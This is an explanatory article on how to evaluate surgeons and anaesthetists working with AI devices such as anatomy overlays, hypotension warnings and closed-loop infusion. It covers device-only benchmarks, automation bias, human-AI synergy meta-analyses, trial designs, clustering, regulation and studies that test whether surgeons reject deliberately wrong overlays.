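# Evaluating clinicians and AI devices as a team in the operating room

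## What a device-only trial leaves out

Surgeons and anaesthetists increasingly work alongside software that interprets video, vital signs or patient records during operations. Some of these devices only display information, while others adjust a drug or move an instrument. Developers usually test a device alone by running it on stored recordings and comparing its outputs with a reference standard, most often experts' answers. A test like this, in which no clinician acts on the outputs, is a device-only trial.

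During an operation, a clinician may notice or miss the device's output and may trust or doubt it, and the result affects the patient. A human-AI team is one or more clinicians and a device, judged by the decisions and actions they produce together. *Artificial Intelligence and the Ethical Foundations of Cardiothoracic Surgery* argues that, because people and systems make decisions jointly in heart and chest surgery, evaluators have to study their interaction as well as the algorithm. The device's own score can't show whether the team performs better or worse than the device alone.

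### The devices

An overlay is colour or lines that a device draws on the live surgical image to mark anatomy or suggest where to cut. Overlays suit keyhole and robotic surgery because the surgeon already works from a video image. *Intraoperative real-time recognition of dissectible layers by artificial intelligence* covers EUREKAα, a program that highlights anatomy during keyhole hernia repair. For *Artificial intelligence–based anatomical recognition improves surgeon decision-making during robotic gastrectomy*, Ishibayashi, Inaki and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 54 videos of stomach operations to identify the pancreas and three nearby blood vessels. *World's first live AI‐assisted augmented reality (AR) robotic colon surgery* describes a three-dimensional overlay that kept anatomy visible "through" the instruments in front of it, though in that single case the surgical team used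 it only for observation.

Surgical navigation is an older technology that tracks an instrument with cameras or magnetic sensors. It plots the instrument's tip on a scan taken before the operation, so a neurosurgeon can see how far a probe is from the optic nerve. Its main weakness is that tissue shifts after the scan.

In anaesthesia, warning systems for low blood pressure analyse the patient's vital signs, often the shape of the arterial pressure wave, and raise an alert minutes before a predicted fall. In closed-loop drug delivery, a sensor might read the brain's electrical activity to estimate how deeply the patient is anaesthetised. A controller then compares the reading with a target, and a pump changes the infusion rate. This cycle repeats automatically, while the anaesthetist sets the target and supervises.

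Finally, some surgical robots carry out a defined subtask under continuous supervision, which is level 2 on a commonly used six-step scale of autonomy. Most others only copy the surgeon's hand movements.

### How the trial works

Suppose engineers build an overlay that marks the common bile duct, the tube that carries bile from the liver to the gut. They test it on 1,000 frames from recorded gallbladder operations. Expert surgeons can see the duct in 400 of these frames and outline it there. The overlay marks a duct in 360 of those 400, so its sensitivity is 90%. It leaves 570 of the other 600 unmarked, so its specificity is 95%.

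Those two figures ignore whether the colour lies in the right place. For that, engineers measure segmentation overlap. If P is the set of pixels the device coloured and G the set the experts outlined, the Jaccard index is

J = |P ∩ G| / |P ∪ G|

If the device marks 9,000 pixels, the experts mark 10,000, and 8,000 of these are the same, the Jaccard index (J) is 8,000/11,000, or 0.73. The index gives every pixel the same weight, so it cannot distinguish a ragged edge in harmless fat from one where the surgeon is about to cut.

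Plain accuracy can mislead even more. *How to "train" a surgeon?* (2026) tested general-purpose models on the critical view of safety, the point in a gallbladder removal when the surgeon has cleared enough tissue to see that only two structures enter the gallbladder. Three of the models scored 71.2%, but their kappa, which measures agreement beyond that expected by chance, was zero. We would expect these results if the models gave the same answer for every image.

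*A Comparative Study in Surgical AI* (Skobelev, Fithian and colleagues, 2026), a current and much larger case, tested whether AI models could name the instruments visible in neurosurgical video. It comes from the University of Chicago's Booth School of Business and the Surgical Data Science Collective, a nonprofit that gathers operation videos. Ten surgeons at seven institutions in the United States, France and Spain donated footage of 66 operations at the base of the skull. Three annotators without clinical experience labelled 67,634 frames, choosing among 31 kinds of instrument. The main score was exact match, which counts a frame as correct only if the model lists every instrument present and no others. On the 20,016 validation frames, always giving the most common combination of instruments scores 13.4%.

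The researchers first tested 19 openly available vision-language models, which take in images and text and answer in text, without training them further. Twelve came from the Qwen family and three were versions of Gemma 3; the rest were MedGemma 3, two Llama 3.2 Vision models and LLaVA 1.5. The best, Qwen3-VL-235B, scored 14.5%. Training on the surgical frames raised Gemma 3 27B's score from 9.8% to 51.1%. YOLOv12-m, an object detector about a thousand times smaller, scored 54.7%.

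Because they could not send private footage to outside companies, the researchers tested commercial models on CholecT50, a public collection of gallbladder operations with only six instruments:

| Model | Exact match on CholecT50 |
|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B, after training on the task | 83.0% |
| YOLOv12-m | 81.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 69.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 66.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 52.4% |
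| Always the commonest combination | 34.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 32.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 30.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B, untrained on the task | 6.9% |

Chicago Booth's own account of the study, *Why AI Can't Yet Perform in the Operating Room*, reports that the small detector beat every large model. This is true for the neurosurgical frames but not for the gallbladder frames. The commercial models also date from March 2026 or earlier, and results like these go out of date quickly.

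No clinician acted on any of the outputs, so the study cannot show how much an error would matter in practice. Surgeons already know which instrument they are holding, so instrument recognition matters as part of another system, perhaps one that counts the cotton patties inside the patient. Exact match penalises a missed patty and a misnamed forceps equally. Daniel Donoho, a neurosurgeon and co-author of the study, told Chicago Booth that he supports letting AI step in or make suggestions while people work, provided that somebody studies each form of interaction closely, shows that it helps, and keeps monitoring its effects in practice.

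Still, device-only trials can do things that no other trial can. Testing nineteen models on 67,634 frames produces about 1.3 million answers, more than any group of surgeons would agree to give. Anyone with the data can also repeat the test on next year's model, which is how the tool-detection contests in *Intuitive Surgical SurgToolLoc and SurgVU Challenges Results* (2023) could run from 2022 to 2025.

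Device-only tests can also find faults before the device is used on a patient. One version of the trained Gemma model missed all 497 instances of the suction microdebrider in the validation frames, after seeing only 94 examples in training. *SurgCheck* (2026) compares a model's answers to ordinary questions about surgical images with its answers to questions that contain fewer verbal hints. A drop in score shows that the model was guessing from the wording. *SurgXBench* (Cheng and Zhao, 2026) mapped which parts of an image surgical models attend to and found that they often rely on weak contextual cues instead of clinically meaningful evidence.

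### From the screen to the patient

During a gallbladder removal, the surgeon means to clip and cut the cystic duct, the short tube that leads out of the gallbladder. If the surgeon is about to mistake the common bile duct for the cystic duct, and the bile-duct overlay leaves the common bile duct unmarked, a device-only trial records one miss. It doesn't record the steps that follow, although what happens to the patient depends on them.

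| Step | How it can fail | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| The screen shows the output | The picture lags, or the colour hides tissue | Delay and legibility |
| The clinician notices it | Attention is elsewhere | Workload (the demand of the task relative to what the person can supply); situation awareness (perceiving what is happening, understanding it, anticipating what comes next) |
| The clinician judges it | The clinician trusts a wrong output or dismisses a right one | Wrong acceptance rate (share of incorrect outputs accepted); wrong rejection rate (share of correct outputs rejected); both for novices and experts separately |
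| The clinician acts | The action comes too late, or each party leaves it to the other | Division of tasks; takeover time (how long the clinician needs to make a first deliberate control action) against the time budget (how long until nobody can prevent the harm) |
| The patient feels the effect | Injury, or no benefit | Complications, deaths, reports of harm |

Another measure, deskilling, applies to the months after the operation. Deskilling occurs when working with the device makes a clinician worse at doing the same task without it.

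A device-only trial doesn't measure how often clinicians catch the device's errors. Suppose a device is wrong in 100 of 1,000 outputs, and clinicians accept 60 of the wrong outputs at one hospital and 10 at another. Six times as many errors reach patients at the first hospital, but a device-only trial would report 90% accuracy at both.

The best-known reason for accepting too much of a device's output is automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on automated systems. It produces errors of commission (following a wrong recommendation despite contrary evidence) and errors of omission (missing a problem because the system gave no alert). The unmarked bile duct could lead to an error of omission. *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery* connects the bias with what Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley called the misuse of automation in a 1997 analysis. According to *Artificial Intelligence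 in Cardiac Surgery and Surgical Training*, time pressure makes the bias worse in surgery, as does the apparent precision of a probability given to two decimal places. Better engineering alone does not remove the bias. *Risk and liability in the deployment of AI systems for surgery*, a white paper from the American surgical society SAGES, lists it among the risks that can arise from a user's interpretation even when the code and data are sound.

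Other errors are out-of-scope outputs, meaning outputs for a patient, anatomy or situation that the device's makers did not design or test it for. *Current Status and Future Projections of Artificial Intelligence–Assisted Ultrasonography* gives examples from nerve blocks, where the anaesthetist guides a needle by ultrasound: a large tumour that distorts the anatomy, severe scarring after injury, or a rare malformation. The software may fail unpredictably in these cases. A device-only trial can detect such failures only if its test set includes these patients, and collections of tidy recordings often lack difficult cases.

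The clinician also affects the device's input. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* describes an experiment outside the operating room in which 20 operators scanned the same five patients with one ultrasound device. The device's accuracy ranged from 40% to 100% depending on the operator. Five patients are too few to estimate the size of this effect reliably, but a test on stored images would not have shown it.

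### Why the operating room is a hard case

Most research on doctors and AI working together comes from settings such as radiology, where the doctor can look again or ask a colleague. *The Cognitive Transaction* (Warner, Stucky and colleagues, 2026) argues that those findings do not carry over easily to anaesthesia, where a critical event leaves effectively no time to deliberate. The anaesthetist is already managing a ventilator, infusion pumps, monitors and an electronic record, which all produce data continuously, and an AI device's output adds to that data.

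Several professionals also care for the same patient. A warning of falling blood pressure reaches the anaesthetist, but the cause may be a bleeding vessel that only the surgeon can see, in which case the warning helps only if one of them tells the other. Some surgical actions also cannot be undone. Cosma, Molnar and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Automated Recognition of Hepatocystic Anatomy During Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy*, cite an analysis of 252 bile duct injuries that attributed 97% of them primarily to a visual illusion in which the surgeon mistook the wrong duct for the right one. An AI overlay that disagrees with the surgeon might correct this error if the surgeon looks at it, but an overlay that makes the same mistake would reinforce it.

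Warner and colleagues propose to make the encounter itself the unit of study. They call it the cognitive transaction: one output, one patient, and the seconds in which a clinician decides what to do. Their example sets a pulse oximeter reading of 88% beside an AI risk score of 0.73. The anaesthetist knows what low oxygen saturation means and can check it against the patient. The score summarises a statistical relationship in some earlier group of patients, usually without a margin of error, and nothing at the bedside can verify it in time. (Oximeters mislead too, when fingers are cold for instance, but clinicians have long learned when to distrust them.)

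Their research agenda has four parts. The first is to study disagreement through structured interviews that reconstruct the clinician's reasoning, rather than only counting agreements, because a clinician who overrides a device may be making a mistake or may have noticed something the model never received. The second is to follow trust across many cases, since a single session cannot show whether a clinician's confidence comes to match the device's reliability. The third is to test displays under simulated time pressure, for example by comparing a coloured flag among the vital signs with a short written prompt. The fourth is to run realistic simulations that record how clinicians reason as a case unfolds, using eye tracking among other instruments. Their paper adds that hospitals could start sooner by logging override rates and response times from tools already in use. Such logs would need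 a later check of which outputs were correct, because an override rate alone does not distinguish correct overrides from mistaken ones.

The paper makes an argument and presents no new data. It draws mainly on risk scores and alerts, and leaves open whether studying the encounter between clinician and device also suits faster blood-pressure prediction or systems that write free text. This approach probably suits closed-loop delivery least. A pump that adjusts itself for two hours may give the anaesthetist nothing to accept or reject, and the danger is then that the anaesthetist sees no reason to step in when they should. The case for studying the encounter is strong for overlays and warnings, though, because they have an effect only through someone's decision.

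### How little of the research includes the clinician

Barati, Ramirez Campos and Doyle (2026), in *Machine Learning for Human-Autonomy Teaming in Surgical Skill Assessment*, reviewed 92 studies of software that rates or analyses surgical technique to assess how ready it was to act as a teammate. Seventy-eight studies discussed clinical integration only briefly, and 14 discussed it in detail. Fifty-three analysed recordings after the event, and 23 demonstrated results during a live task. The reviewers classed 71 as proofs of concept, and 35 had no external validation.

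The label "brief" describes the written discussion of deployment in a paper, not what was tested, and a tool for grading trainees may not need to run live. The two reviewers also initially agreed on the maturity grade of only 67% of the studies and settled the rest by discussion. Even so, researchers who barely discuss the users of their devices probably did not measure those users.

Anatomy recognition in gallbladder surgery is closer to the operating table, but the evidence for it is only somewhat better. Of the 39 reports that Cosma and colleagues examined in detail, 24 described only offline or internal testing. Eight validated a system on later or outside data, six showed that a system could run during real operations, and one followed a system after deployment. None showed fewer bile duct injuries or any other benefit to patients.

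Researchers' incentives are part of the explanation. Writing about medicine in general, Hekler and Buettner (2026) observe in *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* that a result of the form "AI outperforms physicians" brings publication and attention, while studies of how the two perform together take longer and make duller headlines. Regulators have not closed this gap in the evidence. Of 521 AI devices that the US Food and Drug Administration had authorised, 22 had been tested in a randomised controlled trial.

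## Trial designs that separate the clinician, the device and the team

A trial of a human-AI team needs three scores from the same cases: the clinicians' score without the device (H), the device's score in a device-only trial (D), and the clinicians' score with the device (T). In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) distinguish human augmentation, where T is higher than H, from human-AI synergy, where T is higher than both H and D.

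Suppose surgeons working alone find the common bile duct in 70% of frames, a device alone finds it in 85%, and surgeons using the device find it in 78%. The device raises the surgeons' score by 8 points, so there is augmentation, but there is no synergy because the team scores 7 points below the device alone. In some frames, the device is right and the surgeons overrule or ignore it.

A hospital deciding whether to switch the device on should compare the team's performance (T) with the clinician's alone (H), since a surgeon will be operating either way. Vaccaro and colleagues accept this comparison where law, ethics or safety rule out full automation, as they do in nearly all surgery. Comparing T with the better of H and the device's performance alone (D) shows instead whether combining the two adds anything, or whether one of them would do better alone. Even where nobody would let the device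 act alone, a T below D means that the device displayed correct information that the surgeon didn't use in the decision.

This second comparison can be biased against the team. Researchers often use the same cases to identify the better member and to judge the team, and the higher of two scores tends to be inflated by luck. Suppose a clinician and a device would each score 80% in the long run, and each judges 20 frames. Chance moves each score by about 9 points (one standard deviation), so the higher score averages about 85% if their errors are unrelated. A team that would also score 80% in the long run then appears, on average, about 5 points worse than its better member. Using more cases shrinks the bias, and choosing the better member on a separate set of cases removes it.

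### How often a team beats both of its members

Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, in medicine and many other fields. They converted each result to Hedges' g, which puts different kinds of score on one scale:

g = c × (team's mean score − comparison mean) / standard deviation of the scores

Here c is a small-sample correction slightly below 1. The g was 0.64 (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74) against unassisted humans, a medium to large gain, and −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) against the better member working alone. AI usually helped people, but on average the team did worse than its better member would have done alone.

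That average combines two opposite results: teams outperformed both members when humans were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but fell short of the AI when the AI was better (g = −0.54). One group of researchers in the review ran the same experiment on different tasks, with an AI that was 73% accurate on each. People classifying photographs of birds scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. People looking for fake hotel reviews scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, which was below the AI's 73%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to trust the AI. If this holds in surgery, synergy is most likely where the device is weaker than the surgeon, and improving the device could turn a team that outperforms both members into one that performs worse than the device alone.

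Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the exercise for generative AI, using AI agents to find the papers and extract the numbers. Teams again did better than humans alone (g = 0.53) and worse than the better member (g = −0.35, interval −0.52 to −0.18). Only 171 of the 1,955 results, under 9%, included a score for the AI alone, so most of this newer literature cannot be used to test for synergy, meaning whether a team outperforms its better member. Humans checked the agents' work on only 30 papers per stage. Generative models also differ from the image-labelling models behind most surgical overlays.

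In healthcare, few teams of a clinician and an AI seem to perform better than both members working alone. A pooled average does not show how many teams do so. According to *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment*, a meta-analysis of 52 healthcare studies by Liu and colleagues found such teams less often than expected. *From testbeds to high-stakes work* describes a healthcare review, perhaps the same one, in which such teams were rare but weaker gains were common.

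### Crossover video review

The cheapest way to bring clinicians into a trial is to show them recorded operations. In a crossover trial, every surgeon works both with and without the device. The organisers randomly assign each surgeon to start with or without it. The surgeons then switch after a washout period, a gap of weeks or months in which their memories of the cases fade. Each surgeon serves as their own control, so differences in skill between surgeons largely cancel out and a small trial can detect a modest effect.

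The groups swap conditions because of order effects. A surgeon watching a clip for the second time already knows where the bleeding starts, and a surgeon at the end of a long session is tired. If everyone works unassisted first, the benefit of a second look counts as a benefit of the device. Swapping spreads practice and fatigue evenly over both conditions, but it does not prevent carry-over. A surgeon may learn from an overlay where an artery usually runs and remember it after the overlay is gone, which makes the device look less useful than it is. A washout period helps surgeons forget particular frames but probably not anatomy.

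Ishibayashi and colleagues ran two experiments, one without a swap and one with a swap. They recruited 20 surgeons, 12 of them board-certified, who had each assisted in about 100 stomach removals but had led a median of three. In the first experiment, each surgeon watched a 10-to-15-second clip that stopped just before the incision in the peritoneum, the membrane lining the abdomen, along the edge of the pancreas. A badly placed cut here can injure the pancreas. The surgeon drew the best incision line on a still image, then watched the same clip with the overlay and drew a second line on an image that also showed the overlay. The surgeons drew 160 lines across four cases. Three blinded experts who had not helped build the model rated the lines from 1 (clearly unsafe) to 5 (ideal).

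With the overlay, the odds of a score of 1 or 2 were a quarter of what they were without it (odds ratio 0.25, 95% confidence interval 0.15 to 0.41). The mean score rose by 0.64 points (0.39 to 0.89). Odds compare unsafe lines with all the others, so this ratio does not mean that three quarters of the unsafe lines disappeared. If 40% of the unassisted lines had been unsafe, the share with the overlay would be about 14%. If 10% had been unsafe, it would be just under 3%.

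Every surgeon drew the unassisted line first, so the assisted line also benefited from a second viewing. A control group drawing both lines without the overlay would have shown how much repetition alone changed the result. The effect is large enough that repetition probably doesn't explain all of it, but the experiment can't separate the effect of repetition from that of the overlay. It also can't test for synergy, because the overlay marks organs and draws no incision lines, so the device can't be scored alone on this task.

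The second experiment measured how quickly the same surgeons found the common hepatic artery, which supplies the liver, in six new videos. Ten surgeons watched cases 1 to 3 without the overlay and cases 4 to 6 with it, and the other ten did the reverse, so nobody saw a case twice. Surgeons stopped the video once they felt sure they had found the artery. The overlay saved them 9.5 seconds on average (2.2 to 16.8), and every surgeon found the right artery every time, with or without it. The overlay would have looked like a failure in a trial of the device alone, because its Jaccard index for this artery was 0.28.

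Ishibayashi and colleagues also checked whether surgeons got faster from case to case and found no significant trend. They estimated a gain of 0.95 seconds per case, but the confidence interval included gains of up to 3.46 seconds. At that upper limit, surgeons would have become 17 seconds faster between the first case and the sixth, which is more than the overlay saved. The reversed order of the two groups protects the result better than this test does, though that protection is weaker if the groups differed from the start. The paper is inconsistent about how the groups were allocated, describing stratified randomisation in its methods but a balanced, not fully randomised allocation in its limitations.

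In *Artificial intelligence assisted operative anatomy recognition in endoscopic pituitary surgery* (Khan, Valetopoulou and colleagues, 2024), 24 students, trainees and specialists each outlined the sella, the bony hollow that holds the pituitary gland, on six images. The researchers then laid the AI's outline over each drawing and invited changes. The paper calls this a cross-over design, but everyone worked unassisted first. Drawings were graded by Dice score, which is twice the area a drawing shares with the experts' outline, divided by the sum of the two areas. The score rose from 70.7% to 77.5% with the AI, and participants changed 76 of the 144 drawings.

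This procedure tests whether seeing the device's answer improves a decision the clinician has already made, but a live overlay appears on the image before the surgeon has decided anything. The difference may matter because, in Liu and colleagues' 52 studies, clinicians who considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment did better than those who worked in a sequential hand-off.

### Learning during the study

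Participants can also learn about the device during a trial if the design allows it. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 meta-analysis. The typical study had one session and no practice, and the median number of cases was 30. Only ten studies told participants the right answers in any condition.

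When people received feedback, the team's g against its better member was 0.12, compared with −0.17 without feedback, though neither figure clearly differed from zero. The gap was wider where the AI explained its outputs, at 0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without. Explanations may therefore help mainly when people can find out whether the AI was right. None of the studies assigned feedback at random, so something else about the ten that gave it may account for the difference. Berger and colleagues call for experiments that vary feedback.

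A single session of video review may underrate the team, because it tests surgeons on their first day with the device. But surgeons may not learn quickly in practice. A surgeon who overrules a correct overlay without causing harm receives no correction, and an injury may come to light only days later. A trial can measure some of this learning by reporting early and late cases separately and by running one arm with feedback and one without.

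### Parallel video review and the clustering problem

In a parallel trial, the organisers randomly assign half the surgeons to the device and half to plain video, and everyone sees the same cases once. Because each surgeon works in only one condition, there are no order effects between the conditions, no washout period is needed, and the control group cannot learn from the overlay. But differences in skill no longer cancel out as they do in a crossover trial, so if the device group happens to contain the better surgeons, the device will look more effective than it is. Organisers can reduce this risk by sorting surgeons by experience before assigning them, but they still need many more surgeons than a crossover trial would. They also cannot tell which individuals the device helped, since no surgeon worked in both conditions.

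Counting judgements instead of surgeons makes a trial look bigger than it is. Suppose 19 surgeons judge 20 frames each, which gives 380 judgements. A cautious surgeon will be cautious on most frames, so these judgements are not 380 independent pieces of evidence. The design effect measures the loss:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of frames per surgeon and ρ is the within-surgeon correlation, which is 0 if one surgeon's judgements are no more alike than those of different surgeons and 1 if each surgeon's judgements are all the same. If ρ is assumed to be 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9, so the 380 judgements are equivalent to about 380 / 2.9 = 131 independent ones.

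Adding surgeons helps more than adding frames. If the 19 surgeons judge 40 frames each, their 760 judgements carry as much information as about 155 independent ones. Having 38 surgeons judge 20 frames each raises that to about 262 with the same total number of judgements. Under this assumption, 19 surgeons can never supply the equivalent of more than 190 independent judgements, however many frames they look at.

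The formula also ignores the correlation that arises because the surgeons all view the same frames. If smoke hides the duct in one frame, all 19 may miss it, and recruiting more surgeons would not solve that. Mixed-effects models, which Ishibayashi and colleagues used, can account for both sources of correlation by allowing for surgeons who score higher overall and cases that are harder overall. The formula is too pessimistic for a crossover trial, which compares each surgeon with themselves, because a surgeon's general caution affects both sides of the comparison.

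### A study with all three scores

*Artificial Intelligence–Assisted Surgical Scene Recognition* (Williams, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) measured H, D and T on the same surgical images. The device, MACSSwin-T, labels a video frame as containing a cerebral aneurysm or not. A cerebral aneurysm is a bulge in a brain artery, and a surgeon can close off the bulge with a clip. During surgery, the risk that it will burst is highest while the surgeon can see it, so the whole team benefits from knowing when it appears.

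The researchers took 15 frames, seven with an aneurysm and eight without, from four operations and put them in an online survey for neurosurgeons, anaesthetists and operating-room nurses. In September 2022, 230 people answered unassisted. In June 2023, 118 people answered with the device's label for each frame and a map of the image areas that had most influenced the label. The researchers told the second group that the device was 81% accurate.

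| Share of frames labelled correctly | All 15 frames | 7 with an aneurysm | 8 without |
|---|---|---|---|
| All clinicians, unassisted | 69.8% | 75.0% | 65.2% |
| Device alone | 86.7% | 71.4% | 100% |
| All clinicians with the device | 77.9% | 79.5% | 76.6% |
| Neurosurgeons, unassisted | 76.2% | 81.0% | 72.0% |
| Neurosurgeons with the device | 87.9% | 88.8% | 87.2% |

Clinicians did better with the device than without it (odds ratio 1.77, 95% confidence interval 1.44 to 2.17), so the study found augmentation. Its abstract also concludes that assisted humans surpassed both humans and AI alone. This is wrong for the respondents as a whole, who scored 77.9% with assistance against the device's 86.7%. Assisted neurosurgeons did score higher than the device, by one point, and the senior ones reached 92%. But the device judged only 15 frames and got 13 right, which gives a 95% confidence interval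 of about 62% to 96%. The one-point lead is therefore no evidence that assisted neurosurgeons are more accurate than the device alone.

Splitting the results by type of frame is more informative. Assisted clinicians scored higher than both unassisted clinicians and the device on frames with an aneurysm. On frames without one, the device made no mistakes, yet clinicians who could see its answers reported an aneurysm nearly a quarter of the time. Whether this counts as a good team depends on how much harm each error does. A missed aneurysm may leave people unprepared at the most dangerous moment, while a false alarm wastes attention. A single accuracy figure for these 15 frames would hide this trade-off. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend composite scores that weight errors by their expected harm.

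The odds ratio makes the comparison between the two rounds look stronger than it is. The surveys were anonymous, so the researchers could not link one person's answers across the rounds, as a crossover trial would, and nobody assigned respondents to a condition, as in a randomised parallel trial. The mix of respondents also changed. Neurosurgeons made up 38% of the first round and 31% of the second, and the number of senior neurosurgeons fell from 38 to 12. Random assignment within a single survey would have avoided this with almost no extra effort.

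The judgements are also clustered, since all 5,154 concern the same 15 frames from four operations. The statistical model allowed for differences between frames, occupations and grades, but apparently not between individual respondents. The frames were probably easier than average, because the researchers dropped any on which their two expert reviewers disagreed.

### High-fidelity simulation

In high-fidelity simulation, a surgical team operates on a mannequin or artificial organs in a mock operating room, with working monitors and the usual interruptions. This tests people while they operate, which judging stored frames does not. The organisers script the case so that every team faces the same bleed at the same minute. They can also randomise whole teams, record who spoke to whom, and make the device fail on purpose, which would be unethical with a real patient.

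A simulation cannot show how often the device would fail in ordinary use, because the organisers choose the failures. It also cannot show whether patients do better. Participants usually expect something to go wrong and may watch the screen more closely than they would during routine surgery.

Simulations are also expensive to run, and small ones give imprecise results. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, a randomised study from outside the operating room, compared AI-assisted doctors with an AI working alone. The assisted doctors' odds of success were 1.24 times those of the AI, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.45 to 3.44, so the team could have been much worse or much better than the AI alone.

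### Live randomised trials

In a live trial, the organisers randomly assign real operations to be done with or without the device. Assessors who don't know whether the device was used then record complications. Randomisation balances the patients' illnesses and anatomy, and the surgeon works under real pressure. No other design here can show an effect on patients. Such studies are scarce in healthcare generally. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 140 studies, found that researchers usually measured short-term performance on a task rather than results for patients.

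A live trial usually cannot measure D, because no hospital would let an overlay run an operation. Researchers can estimate part of it by later running the device on video of the control operations and scoring its outputs. The surgeon always knows whether the overlay is on, which may change how carefully they work. Detecting an effect on rare injuries also takes a very large trial. If an injury happens in 4 of every 1,000 operations and a device halves that rate, a trial needs nearly 12,000 patients in each arm for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

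The organisers must also decide whom to randomise. Trials of warnings for low blood pressure have randomised patients, which is simple and gives each patient's result nearly full statistical weight. In a trial of an overlay, however, randomising patients would mean that the same surgeon operates on some patients with the overlay and on others without it. Anything the surgeon learned from the overlay would improve later control operations, which would shrink the measured difference even if the device works well.

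Randomising surgeons keeps the two conditions apart but reintroduces the design effect. If 20 surgeons operate on 30 patients each and ρ is 0.05, the design effect is 2.45, so the 600 patients provide about as much information as 245 independent patients. With ten surgeons in each arm, one unusually good surgeon can also skew the result. A compromise is to have each surgeon alternate between blocks of several weeks with and without the device, in random order. This restores the within-surgeon comparison but also brings back some of the carry-over.

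The organisers of any live trial need to define what "with the device" means. In *The SMART-OR Framework for Implementing Artificial Intelligence in the Operating Room*, Lia, Kewalramani and colleagues interviewed surgeons, nurses and engineers about GoNoGoNet, an overlay that marks safe and dangerous zones during gallbladder removal. Some surgeons expected to keep it on throughout, while others would switch it on briefly to check their position. One wanted to see only outputs with at least 90% confidence, and others preferred a yellow zone for uncertain areas. Each of these choices creates a different human-AI team, so a trial that lets surgeons choose will average over those teams unless it records how each surgeon used the device.

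### What reporting guidelines and regulators ask for

Researchers can follow the reporting guidelines for surgical AI studies and still run a trial that cannot separate the effect of the device from the effect of a second look. DECIDE-AI covers early clinical evaluation of decision-support systems, and CONSORT-AI covers randomised trials. Both list what a paper should report, and neither is a condition for selling a device. Khan and colleagues used DECIDE-AI to guide their pituitary study, but every participant drew unassisted first, so any improvement with the device could have come partly from looking twice.

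The good machine learning practice principles that American, Canadian and British regulators published in 2021 come closest to addressing how to evaluate clinicians and AI devices as a team. One of them asks developers to focus on the performance of the human-AI team, not only on the model in isolation. The principles are advisory, as is the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) guidance on human factors, which is mainly about whether the intended users can operate a device safely. A surgeon could pass a test of safe use by reading an overlay correctly and still make no better decisions with it.

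Hekler and Buettner report that about 97% of AI devices reach the American market through the 510(k) route, which requires the maker to show that a product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. This route prioritises similarity over proof of clinical benefit. Of the 521 authorised devices mentioned earlier, makers had validated 144 on past data and 148 prospectively, but a prospective study can still test the device alone. The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance on AI devices emphasises monitoring after approval, including tracking performance. It describes transparency and explainability as "important factors" but does not require them.

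The European Union's AI Act is binding and classes most healthcare AI as high-risk. Makers of high-risk systems must pass a conformity assessment before sale. Article 13 requires instructions for use that state the system's accuracy, limitations, known risks and performance for specific groups of patients. Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system effectively while it is in use and stay aware of automation bias, but it does not require the maker to compare clinicians, device and team in a trial. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) gives the current start dates for the high-risk duties as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system.

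*Risk and liability in the deployment of AI systems for surgery* notes that current surgical systems rest on the assumption that the surgeon will provide critical oversight. But a maker could meet the design duty in Article 14 without knowing how often surgeons overrule a wrong output.

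## Whether clinicians recognise wrong and out-of-scope outputs

To learn how often surgeons overrule a wrong output, researchers have to know which outputs are wrong. Nobody knows this during a real operation, and a good device is wrong too rarely for researchers to wait for enough errors. If a device is wrong in 5% of cases, collecting 71 errors takes about 1,400 cases.

To test whether clinicians recognise wrong outputs, researchers pair some recorded cases with correct outputs and others with outputs that experts agree are wrong. They shuffle the cases and ask clinicians to accept or reject each output. They record the response, the time it took and, after a rejection, what the clinician would do instead. They then calculate the share of wrong outputs that clinicians accepted (the wrong acceptance rate) and the share of correct outputs that they rejected (the wrong rejection rate).

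Many studies report only how often clinicians agree with the device, and neither rate can be calculated from that figure alone. Suppose a device is right in 90 of 100 cases. One surgeon accepts 80 of the correct outputs and none of the wrong ones. Another accepts 70 of the correct outputs and all ten wrong ones. Both agree with the device 80% of the time, but their wrong acceptance rates are 0% and 100%.

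Average time to rejection can mislead if it leaves out clinicians who never reject the wrong output. Suppose ten surgeons see a wrong overlay in a video clip. Four reject it, after 3, 4, 5 and 8 seconds, and six still haven't when the clip ends. The average for the four is 5 seconds, which sounds quick, though most of the group did not reject it. Researchers should keep the six in the analysis as not having rejected the overlay by the end of the clip, and report the share of all ten who had rejected it by each second.

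### Surgeons and wrong incision lines

A study by Morais, Godbole and colleagues in *Surgical Endoscopy* tested surgeons with planted errors. STITCHES's *The surgeon in the loop* (2026), an item in a newsletter for surgeons, gives the main results. Nineteen surgeons judged 20 still frames from robotic gallbladder removals, with overlays suggesting where to cut. The overlays were mock-ups, so the researchers controlled which were wrong.

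The surgeons accepted 43 of 71 wrong overlays (a wrong acceptance rate of 60.6%) and rejected 23.1% of the correct ones (the wrong rejection rate). They responded appropriately, by accepting a correct overlay or rejecting a wrong one, 65.4% of the time. These percentages fit a total of about 231 judgements, 160 of them on correct overlays, so roughly 31% of the overlays were wrong.

These surgeons rejected 28 of the 71 wrong overlays, but they also rejected nearly a quarter of the correct ones. At that rate, they would have rejected about 16 of the wrong overlays without recognising any as wrong. Only the other dozen or so rejections are evidence that they could tell wrong overlays from correct ones.

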